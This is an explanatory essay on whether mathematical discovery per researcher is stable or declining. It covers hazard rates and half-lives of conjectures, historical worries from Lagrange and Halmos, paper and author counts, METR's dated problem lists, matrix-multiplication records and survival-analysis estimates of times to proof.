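# Is the rate of mathematical discovery per researcher stable or declining?

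## What a rate of discovery per researcher means

Mathematical research means finding and proving new statements about numbers, shapes and other abstract structures. The number of people who do it has grown for about two centuries and is still growing. In *Some Patterns of Research in Mathematics*, Agustín-Aquino (2026) drew 401 author profiles at random from MathSciNet, the American Mathematical Society's database of mathematical publications, and found that about 64 per cent had first published before 2005. Since the database held some 334,000 authors in that year, it should now hold about 521,000. That total includes retired and dead mathematicians, such as Helmut Hasse, who died in 1979, so it is not a count of working mathematicians and can only grow. Still, more than a third of the authors in the database began publishing in the last two decades. Mathematicians now produce over a hundred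 thousand papers a year, according to Society records cited by the blogger virginica in *Progress Studies in Mathematics*.

Famous problems still take a very long time to solve. Francis Guthrie asked in 1852 whether four colours are always enough to colour a map so that neighbouring countries differ, and the proof came in 1976. Henri Poincaré's 1904 question about three-dimensional spaces was not answered until 2003. If many times more people now look for proofs, one might expect proofs to arrive many times faster. Perhaps the remaining problems are harder, or the newcomers work on other things, or they get in each other's way. The impression that proofs are not arriving faster may also be wrong, because a problem solved within a year never has time to become famous.

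### The terms

A proof is an argument that leads from accepted assumptions to a statement by steps that other mathematicians can check. A conjecture is a statement that somebody has proposed as probably true but nobody has yet proved. In 1770, Edward Waring published a conjecture he had learned from John Wilson, that every prime number divides one more than the product of all the smaller positive whole numbers. (For 5, the product is 24, and 5 divides 25.) In June 1771, Joseph-Louis Lagrange read the first proof to the Berlin Academy and also showed that no composite number has this property, according to *Joseph-Louis Lagrange* (2008) in the *Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography*.

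Conjectures can also turn out false. Pierre de Fermat believed that every number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime, and checked the cases from n = 0 to n = 4, which give 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537. *The Age of Analysis and the French Revolution*, a chapter on the mathematics of the period, recounts how Leonhard Euler found a single counterexample, which was enough to disprove the conjecture, when he discovered that 641 divides the next number, 4,294,967,297.

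A resolution is a proof or disproof that settles an open problem, so Lagrange and Euler each produced one. The time to proof is the number of years between the statement of a conjecture and its resolution, even if the resolution is a disproof. It was about one year for Wilson's rule, counting from Waring's book, and about ninety years for Fermat's.

The remaining quantities describe a whole collection of problems. Suppose mathematicians have 200 open problems at the start of a year and settle four by the end.

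- The open stock is the number of stated problems that are unresolved at a given date. Here it is 200. If people state ten new problems during the year, it ends at 206, so the stock can grow while mathematicians are busily reducing it.
- The hazard rate is the chance per year that a problem still open gets its resolution. Here it is 4 out of 200, or 2 per cent.
- The half-life is the time after which half of a set of problems has met its resolution. At a steady 2 per cent a year it is about 35 years.
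- Output per researcher is the number of resolutions, or of some other stated unit of discovery, per mathematician per year. If 80 people work on these problems, it is 4 divided by 80, or 0.05: one resolution per person every twenty years.

The half-life follows from the hazard rate only if that rate never changes, as the constant-rate model assumes. If h is the hazard rate, the share of the original problems still open after t years is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. The share reaches one half when ht is about 0.69, so the half-life is 0.69 divided by h. At a hazard rate of 2 per cent a year, 100 of the 200 problems remain after about 35 years, and 50 after about 70. The average time to proof is longer, at 1 divided by h, or 50 years, because a few problems stay open for a very long time and raise the average. The model also has the odd consequence that a problem open for a century has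 the same 2 per cent chance of being proved next year as one stated last week.

One small equation ties these quantities together:

output per researcher = hazard rate × open stock ÷ number of mathematicians

With the numbers above, 0.02 × 200 ÷ 80 again gives 0.05. Most of the confusion about whether mathematics is slowing down comes from using one term of this equation to draw a conclusion about another.

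### Three meanings of "stable"

A stable rate of discovery can mean that each open problem's chance of being resolved in a given year stays the same (a constant hazard rate), that the average mathematician settles as many problems a year as in the past (constant average output), or that each additional mathematician adds as many resolutions as the previous one did (constant marginal output). One of these can hold while the others fail.

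Suppose a hundred mathematicians faced a thousand open problems in 1900, and there were four hundred mathematicians by 2000. If mathematicians had stated just enough new problems to replace the ones they settled, there would still be a thousand open problems in 2000. If the number of open problems had grown as fast as the number of mathematicians, there would be four thousand.

| | Mathematicians | Open stock | Hazard rate | Resolutions a year | Output per mathematician |
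|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 100 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 0.20 |
| 2000, same stock | 400 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 0.05 |
| 2000, larger stock | 400 | 4,000 | 2% | 80 | 0.20 |

The hazard rate is 2 per cent in every row, so anyone who measured only how long conjectures stay open would find a half-life of 35 years in 1900 and in both versions of 2000, and would conclude that the rate of discovery was stable. But in the version of 2000 with the same stock as 1900, output per mathematician has fallen by three quarters. A resolution took five years of one mathematician's work in 1900 and takes twenty in 2000. If the problems and methods are otherwise the same as in 1900, the three hundred extra people have added nothing, so their marginal output is zero.

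That last step depends on its "if". Suppose instead that the problems left in 2000 are four times as hard, so that a hundred mathematicians could by then have settled only five a year. Then the newcomers account for fifteen of the twenty resolutions, and the profession needs them just to keep its output constant. The figures in the table would be the same. Measuring marginal output requires knowing how many problems fewer people would have settled, which no historical record shows directly.

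Constant average output does not guarantee constant marginal output either. If mathematicians often duplicate each other's work, yearly resolutions might rise with the square root of the product of the number of mathematicians and the number of open problems. This rule fits the first and last rows exactly, since both factors grew fourfold and so did resolutions. With the larger stock, where output per mathematician is still 0.20, doubling the number of mathematicians from 400 to 800 without adding problems would raise yearly resolutions from 80 to about 113, a gain of only 33. Under this rule, an extra mathematician added half as much as the average one throughout the century, even though the hazard rate and average output stayed constant.

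The hazard rate can also fall while each researcher remains as productive as before. If the four hundred mathematicians had 8,000 open problems and still settled 80 a year, the hazard rate would have halved to 1 per cent and conjectures would stay open twice as long, because people had posed problems faster than they could settle them.

### Lagrange's mine and Halmos's list

Mathematicians worried about a decline in discovery long before anyone tried to measure it. In the best-known remark, Lagrange wrote to his mentor Jean d'Alembert on 21 September 1781 that mathematics was like a mine, and that people would sooner or later have to abandon it unless they found new veins of ore. Hankins (1985), in *Mathematics and the Exact Sciences*, gives the date and the addressee, and the letters between the two men fill the thirteenth volume of Lagrange's collected works, published in 1882. English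 versions differ on how deep the mine already was. The one at the head of *Modern Geometry after the End of Mathematics* (2005) has "already very deep", while the quotation page *Joseph Louis Lagrange* has "maybe already too deep". Both include the condition about new veins and Lagrange's guess that chairs of geometry might one day become what chairs of Arabic were in the universities of his time.

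Hankins traces Lagrange's warning back to Bernard de Fontenelle in 1699, and Denis Diderot predicted in 1754 that within a century Europe would not have three great geometers (then a word for any mathematician) left. Historians disagree about d'Alembert's view. Morris Kline, quoted in *Modern Geometry after the End of Mathematics*, counts him among those who thought mathematics had nearly run out of ideas, while Hankins says he urged his colleagues to trust the future. In 1810 Jean-Baptiste-Joseph Delambre, reviewing the progress of the mathematical sciences since 1789, saw insurmountable difficulties in almost every branch and little left to do but improve details. His words appear in translation in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Jean-Baptiste-Joseph Delambre*.

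These forecasts did badly. When Diderot's century ran out in 1854, Gauss, Cauchy, Dirichlet and Riemann were all alive. Lagrange's prediction is harder to call wrong, since he made it conditional on nobody finding new veins, and people found them. One came from his own earlier work. *Joseph-Louis Lagrange* points to his 1771 memoir on solving algebraic equations, which, like a parallel study by Alexandre-Théophile Vandermonde, contains the idea of a permutation group. Évariste Galois later named the idea, and group theory became one of the main subjects of modern algebra. So Lagrange may well have been right that the existing methods were yielding less and less, but have failed to see the importance of what he had already found. The letter also partly reflects his own mood, since just before the passage on the mine he says he cannot tell whether he will still be doing geometry in ten years.

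Two centuries later, the American mathematician Paul Halmos asked "Has Progress in Mathematics Slowed Down?" in an article for the seventy-fifth anniversary of the Mathematical Association of America in 1990. His answer, quoted by virginica, was "clearly and decisively no". In the opening, reprinted in MacTutor's *Paul Halmos's "popular" papers*, Halmos imagined taking a time machine back to Richard Dedekind, who died in 1916, and asked what one could teach him. He spent some months going through every volume of *Mathematical Reviews* and a few dozen other journals, and sorted what he found into concepts, explosions and developments. Cook (2013) explains in *Concepts, explosions, and developments* that concepts are new frameworks and vocabulary, such as category theory, and explosions are solutions of old problems that make the newspapers. Halmos's list had 22 items, including the four colour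 theorem, the fast Fourier transform (a quick way to split a signal into its frequencies) and the Monte Carlo method (calculation by random sampling).

Halmos's list of 22 substantial things that Dedekind did not know is enough to refute anyone who thinks mathematics had no discoveries left to make in 1916. But Halmos was counting what the whole profession had found, which comes to about one item every three and a half years over 75 years. To turn that into output per researcher, one would have to divide by the number of mathematicians, which rose steeply over the same period. If an equally careful judge had picked 22 items for the 75 years before 1916, the total rate would look stable, but output per mathematician would have fallen a long way. The length of such a list also depends partly on readers' patience, since an author with one article to fill will probably stop at around twenty items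 whether the period produced many discoveries or few.

Hindsight also biases these lists, and not always in the same direction. virginica points to Paul Abad's list of the hundred greatest theorems, more than 75 of which date from before 1900, although mathematicians have published millions more papers since then than before. This looks like a steep decline, but it may equally reflect how long a theorem takes to become a classic and the fact that nobody passes down trivial ancient theorems.

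Lists that look forward have a different weakness because they can omit fields that later become important. David Hilbert's 23 problems of 1900 are the most famous such list, and over half of them now have at least a partial solution. But Atiyah, in *Mathematics in the 20th Century* (2001), remarks that topology, the study of shapes that one may stretch but not tear, hardly figured on Hilbert's list, whereas Poincaré saw that it would be important. It became one of the century's central fields. A count of solved Hilbert problems leaves out most of that work, which is the kind of new vein Lagrange was hoping for.

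Halmos changed his emphasis, and perhaps his mind, about what to count. In a 1980 article, also extracted in MacTutor, he argued that mathematics really consists of problems and solutions, which would make resolutions the natural unit. Ten years later he included whole frameworks alongside them, and he criticized two of the biggest resolutions of his time. The proof of the four colour theorem required a computer to check 1,936 cases, and the classification of finite simple groups (the building blocks of all finite groups) took up about 10,000 journal pages. Cook reports that Halmos thought neither was a good proof because they established the truth but gave little insight, though he expected later mathematicians to simplify both. A count of resolutions gives each of them the same weight as a proof that changes how people think.

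### Why the answer matters

Governments and companies want to know how much more knowledge they get when they put more people on research. In most fields this is nearly impossible to answer, because output has no natural unit and progress depends on instruments and money as well as people. Economists who have tried, mostly with industrial data, report that ideas are getting harder to find. Mathematics is easier to study than most fields because conjectures and their resolutions can be dated, other mathematicians can check whether a resolution is correct, and for most of the subject's history the main input was people thinking.

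AI systems already produce proofs, and many forecasters expect them to multiply the effort that goes into research of every kind. How much that would speed up progress depends on marginal output. If the four hundred mathematicians with 4,000 open problems increased their effort tenfold while the problems stayed the same, resolutions would rise from 80 a year to 800 if marginal output were constant, and to about 250 under the square-root rule. If extra workers added nothing, resolutions would stay at 80. A century of steady 2 per cent hazard rates is consistent with all three outcomes, so telling which to expect requires knowing how many problems were open and how many people were trying to solve them, as well as the dates of proofs.

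## Choosing what to count as a discovery and who counts as a researcher

Calculating output per researcher requires choosing what to count as output and whom to count as a researcher. For output, people have used papers, solved problems from a fixed list, improvements to a numerical record, and statistics on the network of citations between papers. The count of researchers can include anyone from the whole population of the world to only the few people who understand a particular problem. Some of these quantities have grown about twentyfold since the 1940s and others have barely changed, so the choice can determine whether the rate appears stable or declining.

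### Papers

Papers are the easiest thing to count. Since 1940 the journal *Mathematical Reviews*, now online as MathSciNet, has tried to list every research paper in mathematics. Lohwater's *Mathematical Literature* (1967) gives the early figures: 2,224 papers in 1940, 1,770 in 1944 during the war, 7,977 in 1956 and 12,907 in 1965. Lohwater thought the annual number was rising by about 500 papers each year rather than exponentially, which would have brought it to about 30,000 by 2000. Grossman's *Patterns of Collaboration in Mathematical Research* (2002) counts 587,000 papers for the 1990s, an average of about 59,000 a year and nearly twice that forecast.

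The growth rate of the mathematical literature depends heavily on the source and the years chosen. In the American Mathematical Society's *Math in the time of coronavirus* (2021), Edward Dunne, the executive editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, compared several databases. From 2013 to 2019, the number of mathematics articles grew by 3.2 per cent a year in Web of Science, a commercial index of selected journals, and by 6.2 per cent a year on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before publication. At those rates, the literature would double in about 22 years and 11.5 years respectively. From 2010 to 2020, the rates were 4.2 and 8.0 per cent. Part of arXiv's growth probably comes from mathematicians who began posting their papers there without writing more of them.

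A harder problem is that many papers contain nothing new. The historian Kenneth May tried to find out how many in a 1968 study, abridged in Czech as *Růst matematické literární produkce a její kvalita* (May 1970). He chose the theory of determinants (numbers calculated from a square table of coefficients, which show whether a system of linear equations has exactly one solution) because Thomas Muir had compiled a chronological bibliography of it up to 1920. May sorted its 1,707 titles by what they contributed. Only 235, or 14 per cent, contained new ideas or results. Another 350 repeated known results, and 737 were trivial. The rest were applications, textbooks and surveys, and some titles fell into more than one category. May suspected that 14 per cent was too high. By 1900 other authors had rediscovered one result of 1851 ten times, although it had appeared in a leading journal, and Muir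 admitted that many of his own early articles unknowingly repeated older work.

The yearly number of titles on determinants rose from fewer than two to about fifty, while the number containing new ideas or results stayed at around three. Someone who counted every title as a discovery would therefore have seen twenty-five-fold growth when there was almost none.

May rightly warned against extending this to the whole of mathematics. He judged titles in hindsight, calling one trivial if neither he nor Muir had found an idea in it that later proved fruitful. Determinants were also an ageing subject. Derek Price found in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (1951) that a broad field such as physics keeps growing exponentially, while the literature on determinants grew exponentially only up to a point and then linearly. If the most active mathematicians had moved on to newer subjects,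 new results could have multiplied across mathematics while staying flat in the study of determinants.

Papers have probably become a worse measure since then. *Making sense of the mathematics literature* (Dunne, 2024) describes one mathematics journal that went from 118 articles in 2019 to 1,602 in 2023, and another that went from about 100 a year to 1,706 within a decade. Database editors have become stricter in response. *Mathematical Reviews* accepts only about 17 per cent of the journals proposed to it. According to Hulek and Teschke's *How do mathematicians publish?*, its European counterpart, zbMATH Open, began to insist on new mathematical results after the number of supposedly mathematical publications rose sharply in the 2010s. A change in either database's growth may therefore reflect a change in editorial policy. Language models have made worthless papers even easier to produce.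 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told the research organisation Epoch AI that in two months he had counted 12 or 13 new arXiv papers in algebraic geometry that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in that field, and that all but one were nonsense.

Good mathematicians may write few papers. In a statement on rates of publication, the American Mathematical Society examined the 40 mathematicians who won Sloan Fellowships, an award for outstanding young researchers, in 2005 and 2006. Over the previous five years, 70 per cent of them had averaged two articles a year or fewer. Some discoveries never become papers. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) writes that his best theorem exists only as a remark at the bottom of the last slide of a talk, and that announcing it there removed anyone else's incentive to write it up.

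### Problems on a fixed list

The number of problems resolved on a fixed list doesn't rise just because mathematicians write more papers. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used AI agents to find out when problems on several such lists were resolved, and warned that mistakes probably remain. It covered Hilbert's problems of 1900, Stephen Smale's list of 1998, the seven Millennium Prize Problems of 2000, Ben Green's working list in number theory and neighbouring fields, and the Open Problems Project, a list of 78 problems in computational geometry.

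| List | Problems | Resolved | Years | Average hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert | 28 | 12 | 1900–2025 | 0.4% |
| Smale | 18 | 4 | 1998–2025 | 0.9% |
| Millennium Prize | 7 | 1 | 2000–2025 | 0.6% |
| Green | 101 | 13 | 2019–2025 | 2.0% |
| Open Problems Project, from 2011 | 65 | 4 | 2011–2025 | 0.4% |

The last column gives the yearly hazard rate that would produce each score in the constant-rate model. The counts stop at the end of 2025 because AI systems then began to change them. The most dramatic change came with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) dates to 20 November 2026.

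Green's 2 per cent is five times Hilbert's 0.4 per cent, but the difference may reflect how the problems were chosen rather than how fast mathematicians work. Hilbert chose problems to guide a century of research, while Green keeps a list of things he would like to know and revises it himself. The totals are also small. If resolutions arrive at random, a total of 13 will typically be off by three or four in either direction, and the rate for the Millennium problems is based on a single resolution, Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture.

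The rate of discovery also depends on what counts as solved. METR split Hilbert's 23 problems into 28 parts. Twelve have a dated resolution, the latest being Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof about packing spheres in 1998. Seven were still open, and the other nine were disputed, partly solved or too vague to score. The 0.4 per cent in the table is the rate if those nine count as unresolved. It doubles to 0.8 per cent if they are left out and rises to 1.1 per cent if they count as solved, so the choice changes the rate by more than a factor of two.

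Researchers had settled 13 of the problems in the Open Problems Project by 2010, and have settled only four more since, in 2015, 2019, 2023 and 2024. This looks like a clear slowdown, but METR could not find out when each problem was added to the list. We therefore can't tell how long the first 13 took, and the table is based on the assumption that all the others were already listed by 2010. The easy problems may also have been settled first, or computational geometers may have lost interest in questions that had excited them twenty years earlier, as mathematicians did with determinants.

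### Records on a single quantity

Some problems yield a number that researchers can keep improving. The best-documented case is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The school method for multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Cutting a large table into four blocks, applying his method, and repeating the process on the blocks reduces the total to about n^2.8074. (Raising 2 to this exponent gives 7.) Researchers have since tried to lower the exponent further.

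According to METR's history of the record, the exponent for matrix multiplication fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, and then only to 2.371339 by 2024. The average yearly improvement was about 170 times smaller after 1990 than before. Ignoring constant factors, the progress up to 1990 cuts the work of multiplying matrices with ten thousand rows about fifty-fold, and the progress since then cuts the remaining work by 4 per cent.

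The slowdown remains even if we measure progress as a share of the gap left to close, which allows for improvements shrinking as a record approaches its limit. The exponent can't go below 2, because any method has to write down n² answers. Researchers closed more than half of the gap to 2 before 1990 and have since closed about 1 per cent of what remained.

Six of the improvements came after 2010, though, or one every two to three years. The field looks busy if we count new records but almost stagnant if we measure their size. Nobody knows the true exponent, so we cannot tell which description is fairer. If it is close to 2.37, the steps are tiny because researchers have nearly finished the job, but if it is 2, they have made little progress toward it in more than thirty years.

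Records have the advantage of exact dates and sizes, but each covers a very small part of mathematics, and people tend to remember the ones with a dramatic history. METR also gathered records for sphere packing and for exponents in number theory, but decided it did not understand them well enough to say anything about the speed of progress.

### The knowledge quantification index

A more ambitious approach is to measure all knowledge at once from how papers cite each other. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, using 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 to calculate a knowledge index for each year from 1920 onwards.

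They draw an arrow from every paper to each later paper that cites it. Next they give each paper a volume, which is the number of papers citing it plus a share of the volume of each of those papers. A citing paper with ten references passes a tenth of its own volume back to each of the ten. A paper therefore has a large volume if a lot of later work descends from it. Take a paper with volume V and d references, and suppose that one of its references has volume U. If W is the total volume of the network, that reference contributes

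−(V ÷ dW) × log₂(V ÷ dU)

and the index is the sum of these contributions over all references in all papers. The first factor is the share of the whole network that descends through this particular link. The logarithm gives the number of bits, or yes-or-no questions, that it takes to pick out this branch from everything else that descends from the earlier paper.

The sum also equals the difference between two entropies, which measure uncertainty in bits. The first is the uncertainty about where a citation belongs if we treat the papers as an unsorted collection. The second is the uncertainty that remains once we know how the papers descend from each other. Kang and colleagues treat the uncertainty that the structure removes as the amount of knowledge in the network.

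They found that the number of publications grew exponentially while the index grew almost in a straight line, both overall and in each of 19 disciplines, including mathematics. (They also found no significant trend in the time to proof for 61 mathematical conjectures.) About 9 per cent of publications accounted for 91 per cent of the index. The number of papers published each year rose, but together they added about the same amount to the index, so the average new paper added less and less. If the number of researchers also grew exponentially, output per researcher must have fallen steeply by this measure.

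However, the logarithm in the formula makes the straight line less surprising. If n papers cite a founding paper and one later paper cites each of those n, there are 2n citations, so W is 2n. The founding paper's volume is also 2n, so it contributes nothing to the index. The n papers that cite it each have volume 1 and contribute (1 ÷ 2n) × log₂(2n), while the newest papers have no volume yet and contribute nothing. The index is therefore half of log₂(2n), which is 1 bit when n is 2, 1.5 bits when n is 4 and 2 bits when n is 8. Every doubling of the literature adds half a bit, so if the literature doubles every eleven years, the index rises by half a bit every eleven years.

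Real citation networks are far messier, but a literature that grows exponentially and keeps roughly the same shape will still produce a nearly straight line, regardless of the quality of its papers. The slope is more informative, because Kang and colleagues found that it tended to change when a field had produced an unusually disruptive paper, meaning one that later authors cite without citing the work it builds on. This is some evidence that the index reflects real intellectual events, but not much evidence that the total amount of knowledge grows linearly. Two to the power of the index is an equally legitimate way of reading bits, and it grows exponentially in the same data. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the index is not yet widely accepted and that it ignores the content of the papers.

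### Counting the mathematicians

World population is the crudest denominator. It makes sense if mathematical talent is spread evenly and a constant share of people get the chance to use it. But Grossman found that between the 1940s and the 1990s the number of publishing mathematicians grew by 6 per cent a year while world population grew by less than 2 per cent, so that share was rising fast.

New doctorates are easy to date. Lohwater reports that American universities awarded 160 in mathematics in 1949–50 and 483 in 1964–65, a growth rate of 7.6 per cent a year, and virginica cites the Mathematics Genealogy Project for a large worldwide rise since 1961. But doctorates measure how many people join the profession each year, and the size of the profession changes much more slowly. If a country awards 100 doctorates a year and careers last thirty years, it has 3,000 mathematicians. If it then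 doubles its doctorates, it has 3,100 a year later and takes thirty years to reach 6,000. Dividing discoveries by new doctorates would show productivity halving immediately, even though the number of mathematicians had hardly changed. Doctorates also count many people who never do research again.

Counting publishing authors comes closer to measuring the number of researchers. Grossman counted 10,000 in the 1940s, 24,000 in the 1950s and 192,000 in the 1990s. The war depressed the first figure, so the growth from the 1950s onwards, 5.3 per cent a year, is probably the best long-run estimate. It still depends on who counts as an author. Hulek and Teschke found that about 44 per cent of all authors in zbMATH Open have only one publication, often a paper drawn from a doctoral thesis. In their data, the number of people publishing in a given year has grown much faster than the number of publications,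 while the number of established authors, with more than nine publications over their careers, has grown much more slowly. They suspect that many of the extra people were added as co-authors on a few papers. Counting only established authors excludes these people, but it also excludes young mathematicians who have not had time to write ten papers, so the count always falls off in the most recent years.

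Cumulative counts of authors are even less useful. Agustín-Aquino estimated that MathSciNet had 521,000 authors, which is probably too low because the estimate rests on a total for 2005 that is smaller than the 337,454 authors Grossman had already counted through 1999. If new authors kept arriving at the pace of the 1990s until 2005, the true number today is above 600,000.

The ideal denominator would be full-time equivalents, which count a mathematician who spends half the week on research as half a researcher. If universities doubled the time mathematicians spent teaching, the number of authors might stay the same while the hours of research fell, and each author would look less productive even if discoveries had become no harder to make. No worldwide series of full-time equivalents seems to exist for mathematics.

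### One series with two answers

Grossman's figures show how much the denominator matters. The table divides the number of papers in each decade by two different denominators. One is world population, estimated using growth of 2 per cent a year. The real rate was lower, so papers per head rose by at least as much as the table shows.

| Decade | Papers | Publishing authors | Papers per author | Papers per head of world population (1940s = 1) |
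|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 30,000 | 10,000 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 1950s | 80,000 | 24,000 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 1960s | 168,000 | 51,000 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 1970s | 294,000 | 97,000 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| 1980s | 439,000 | 144,000 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| 1990s | 587,000 | 192,000 | 3.1 | 7.3 |

Mathematical productivity rose more than sevenfold in fifty years when measured per person in the world, but did not change when measured per author. Authors are clearly the better denominator for a question about researchers, and the sevenfold rise only reflects a growing share of humanity writing mathematics papers.

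Grossman himself reported a third result, that the average number of papers per author rose by nearly half, from 3.41 in the 1940s to 4.97 in the 1990s. He suggested that collaboration might explain part of the increase. It explains all of it, because his averages credit every co-author with a whole paper, and the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.10 to 1.63. Dividing papers per author by authors per paper gives 3.10 in the 1940s and 3.05 in the 1990s. Collaboration has continued to grow since. According to the American Mathematical Society's *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics*, papers with four or more authors roughly tripled between 1999–2003 and 2009–2013, while single-author papers became slightly rarer.

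More recent figures can also overstate growth in productivity, because a database that has been running for longer contains more complete careers. Agustín-Aquino found that the median author now has three papers, compared with two in Grossman's data, but the median is still two among authors who first published in 2000 or later.

The number of papers per author has been stable for as long as anyone has counted it properly, but the number of discoveries per author may not have been. If new results had stayed flat while papers multiplied, as happened in the theory of determinants, discoveries per author would have fallen by about 95 per cent between the 1940s and the 1990s, and the table's figures for papers per author would be the same. Litt leans towards stability. He told Epoch AI that growth in mathematical output probably comes largely from the growing number of mathematicians, but that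 it is hard to find any proxy for measuring it.

### What a good pair would look like

The numerator should be based on a set of problems that somebody chose before the results came in, so that hindsight doesn't affect the choice. It should include dates for both the question and the answer, which the Open Problems Project lacks. The problems should also be weighted by importance, because a count that treats the Riemann hypothesis and an exercise on determinants as one discovery each will mostly measure exercises. Ideally, the weights would also be set in advance, but this is difficult because mathematicians often learn how important a problem is only from the proof.

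The denominator should then count the people who could have produced that output, which usually means far fewer people than the whole profession. In Agustín-Aquino's sample, the most common main field was operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, with 8.5 per cent. Number theory had 1.75 per cent, or seven people, which scales up to about 9,000 number theorists, past and present, in the whole database. If the profession grew fivefold mainly by adding statisticians and operations researchers, dividing the number of resolved problems in number theory by the number of all mathematicians would show a steep decline even if number theorists were as productive as before.

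Even a count of 9,000 researchers may be far too high. Litt thinks that mathematicians are so specialised that often only about ten people know what all the words in a problem mean, and that some problems stay open because none of the ten has had time to think about them. If only those ten count, one more person greatly increases the effort available for the problem, while a thousand new mathematicians in other fields don't increase it. Conjectures with known dates come closest to a good measure of discovery, but the usual collections don't weight them by importance or record who tried and failed to resolve them.

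## Estimating how long conjectures take to be proved

Most attempts to measure times to proof start from Wikipedia's list of conjectures, and in 2012 more than half of the usable entries were still open. Statisticians call an open conjecture censored because we know only a minimum for its time to proof. One stated in 1912 and still open in 2012, for example, will take at least a hundred years. Leaving out open conjectures makes proofs seem to arrive faster than they do, because slow problems are the most likely to be missing. Medical statisticians have methods for trials in which some patients are still alive at the end, and these methods also work for conjectures. The results suggest a hazard rate of roughly 0.6 to 1 per cent a year, or a half-life of about 70 to 117 years for well-known conjectures.

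### The constant-rate model

In the constant-rate model, the share of problems still open after t years is e^(−ht). If a year is divided into n equal parts, the chance that a problem stays open through one part is 1 − h/n. The chance that it stays open all year is therefore (1 − h/n)^n, which approaches e^(−h) as n grows. At 2 per cent a year, the formula leaves 36.8 per cent of problems open after fifty years. Subtracting 2 per cent of the remaining problems once a year leaves 36.4 per cent, so it makes little difference whether the rate is applied yearly or continuously.

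The average time to proof is the area under this curve, 1/h, because each problem adds one year to the total for every year it stays open. On the day a conjecture is stated, the chance per year that it will be resolved at exactly age t is h × e^(−ht), because it must stay open for t years and then be resolved.

*Parametric Survival Distributions*, a chapter on survival statistics, describes the constant-rate model as simple to fit and interpret but often too restrictive, since the rate does not depend on a problem's age. For conjectures, the rate could rise with age as mathematicians develop better tools, or fall as the easier problems are solved. A constant rate is a reasonable starting point because it requires only one number.

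### Resolutions divided by years at risk

Take five invented problems. Mathematicians solved three of them after 10, 40 and 100 years, and the other two have been open for 50 and 150 years. Together the five have spent 350 years waiting for a solution, and three solutions came. The simplest estimate of the hazard rate is

h = 3 ÷ 350 = 0.0086

or about 0.9 per cent a year. The half-life is then 81 years and the average time to proof 117 years. If we leave out the two open problems, the estimate becomes 3 ÷ 150, or 2 per cent a year, and the half-life drops to 35 years. The open problems contribute no solutions, but they do contribute 200 years in which nobody found one.

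Rodríguez, in *Censoring and The Likelihood Function*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, shows why this is the best estimate when the rate is constant. Each solved problem has a likelihood of h × e^(−ht), as above. For an open problem we know only that it has lasted t years, so its likelihood is e^(−ht). Multiplying the five together gives

h³ × e^(−350h)

This product is small when h is close to zero, because three solutions would then be unlikely, and small when h is large, because so many years of waiting would then be unlikely. It is largest at h = 3/350. In general, if there are D resolutions in T years at risk, the same calculation estimates h as D/T, which is the formula demographers use for a death rate.

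The standard error of the rate is roughly √D/T. Here it is 0.5 percentage points, so the data fit a rate of 0.4 per cent about as well as one of 1.4 per cent. The relative error depends only on D, the number of resolutions. With 60 resolutions it is about 13 per cent, and adding open problems to the list barely reduces it.

The method also requires that the time when observation of a problem ends be unrelated to the problem's chances of being solved. A fixed closing date meets this condition, since compiling the data in January 2012 had no effect on how hard any conjecture was. A list whose editors quietly dropped old conjectures that everyone had given up on would violate it.

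### The Kaplan–Meier curve

Dividing resolutions by years at risk gives a single rate even if the true rate varies. In 1958, Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a way to estimate the share of cases surviving to each age without assuming that survival follows a particular curve.

The estimator considers only the ages at which a resolution occurred. At each one it asks what fraction of the problems known to have lasted that long stayed open, and it multiplies these fractions together. For the same five problems, this gives:

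| Age in years | Problems known to have lasted this long | Resolutions at this age | Kaplan–Meier share still open | Constant-rate share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% | 92% |
| 40 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% | 71% |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% | 42% |

The problem that has been open for 50 years counts among the four at age 40 because we know it survived that long. By age 100 it has dropped out of the calculation without lowering the curve, since nobody knows whether or when it will be solved. The problem that has been open for 150 years stays in throughout, and because it is still unsolved, the curve ends at 30 per cent rather than zero. A Kaplan–Meier curve reaches zero only if the longest-lasting problem on the list has been solved.

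The Kaplan–Meier curve first falls below one half at 100 years, which makes the half-life 100 years instead of 81. Three resolutions are too few for this difference to mean anything, but on a longer list the comparison would help test whether the hazard rate is constant. The logarithm of the Kaplan–Meier share falls in a straight line if the rate is constant, and the line flattens with age if old problems are harder to solve than young ones.

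### From 18 problems to 144

The recent discussion began with an attempt published in *New Scientist* in December 2010. Hisano and Sornette (2012) report in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* that Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used 18 solved mathematical problems to forecast when a famous open one, P versus NP, would be solved. They based the forecast on the share of the 18 that had been solved within each number of years. A reader pointed out on the magazine's website that they had left out unsolved problems. In the five-problem example, leaving those out more than doubles the estimated rate. A correspondent objected in a letter published in February 2011 that such a forecast assumes mathematics works the same way over time, although the number of mathematicians has grown and their methods have probably improved.

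Hisano and Sornette tried to address both objections. They took about 160 conjectures from Wikipedia's list and looked for the original source of each to find when it was stated and when, if ever, it was settled. They could not date 16. That left 144, of which 60 had been proved or disproved by January 2012 and 84 were still open.

Hisano and Sornette also found that the number of conjectures mathematicians stated each year had been growing by about 2 per cent a year, which triples it every 55 years. They used world population, which grew by about 1.8 per cent a year over a similar period, as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians, but acknowledged that this probably understates the growth of the profession.

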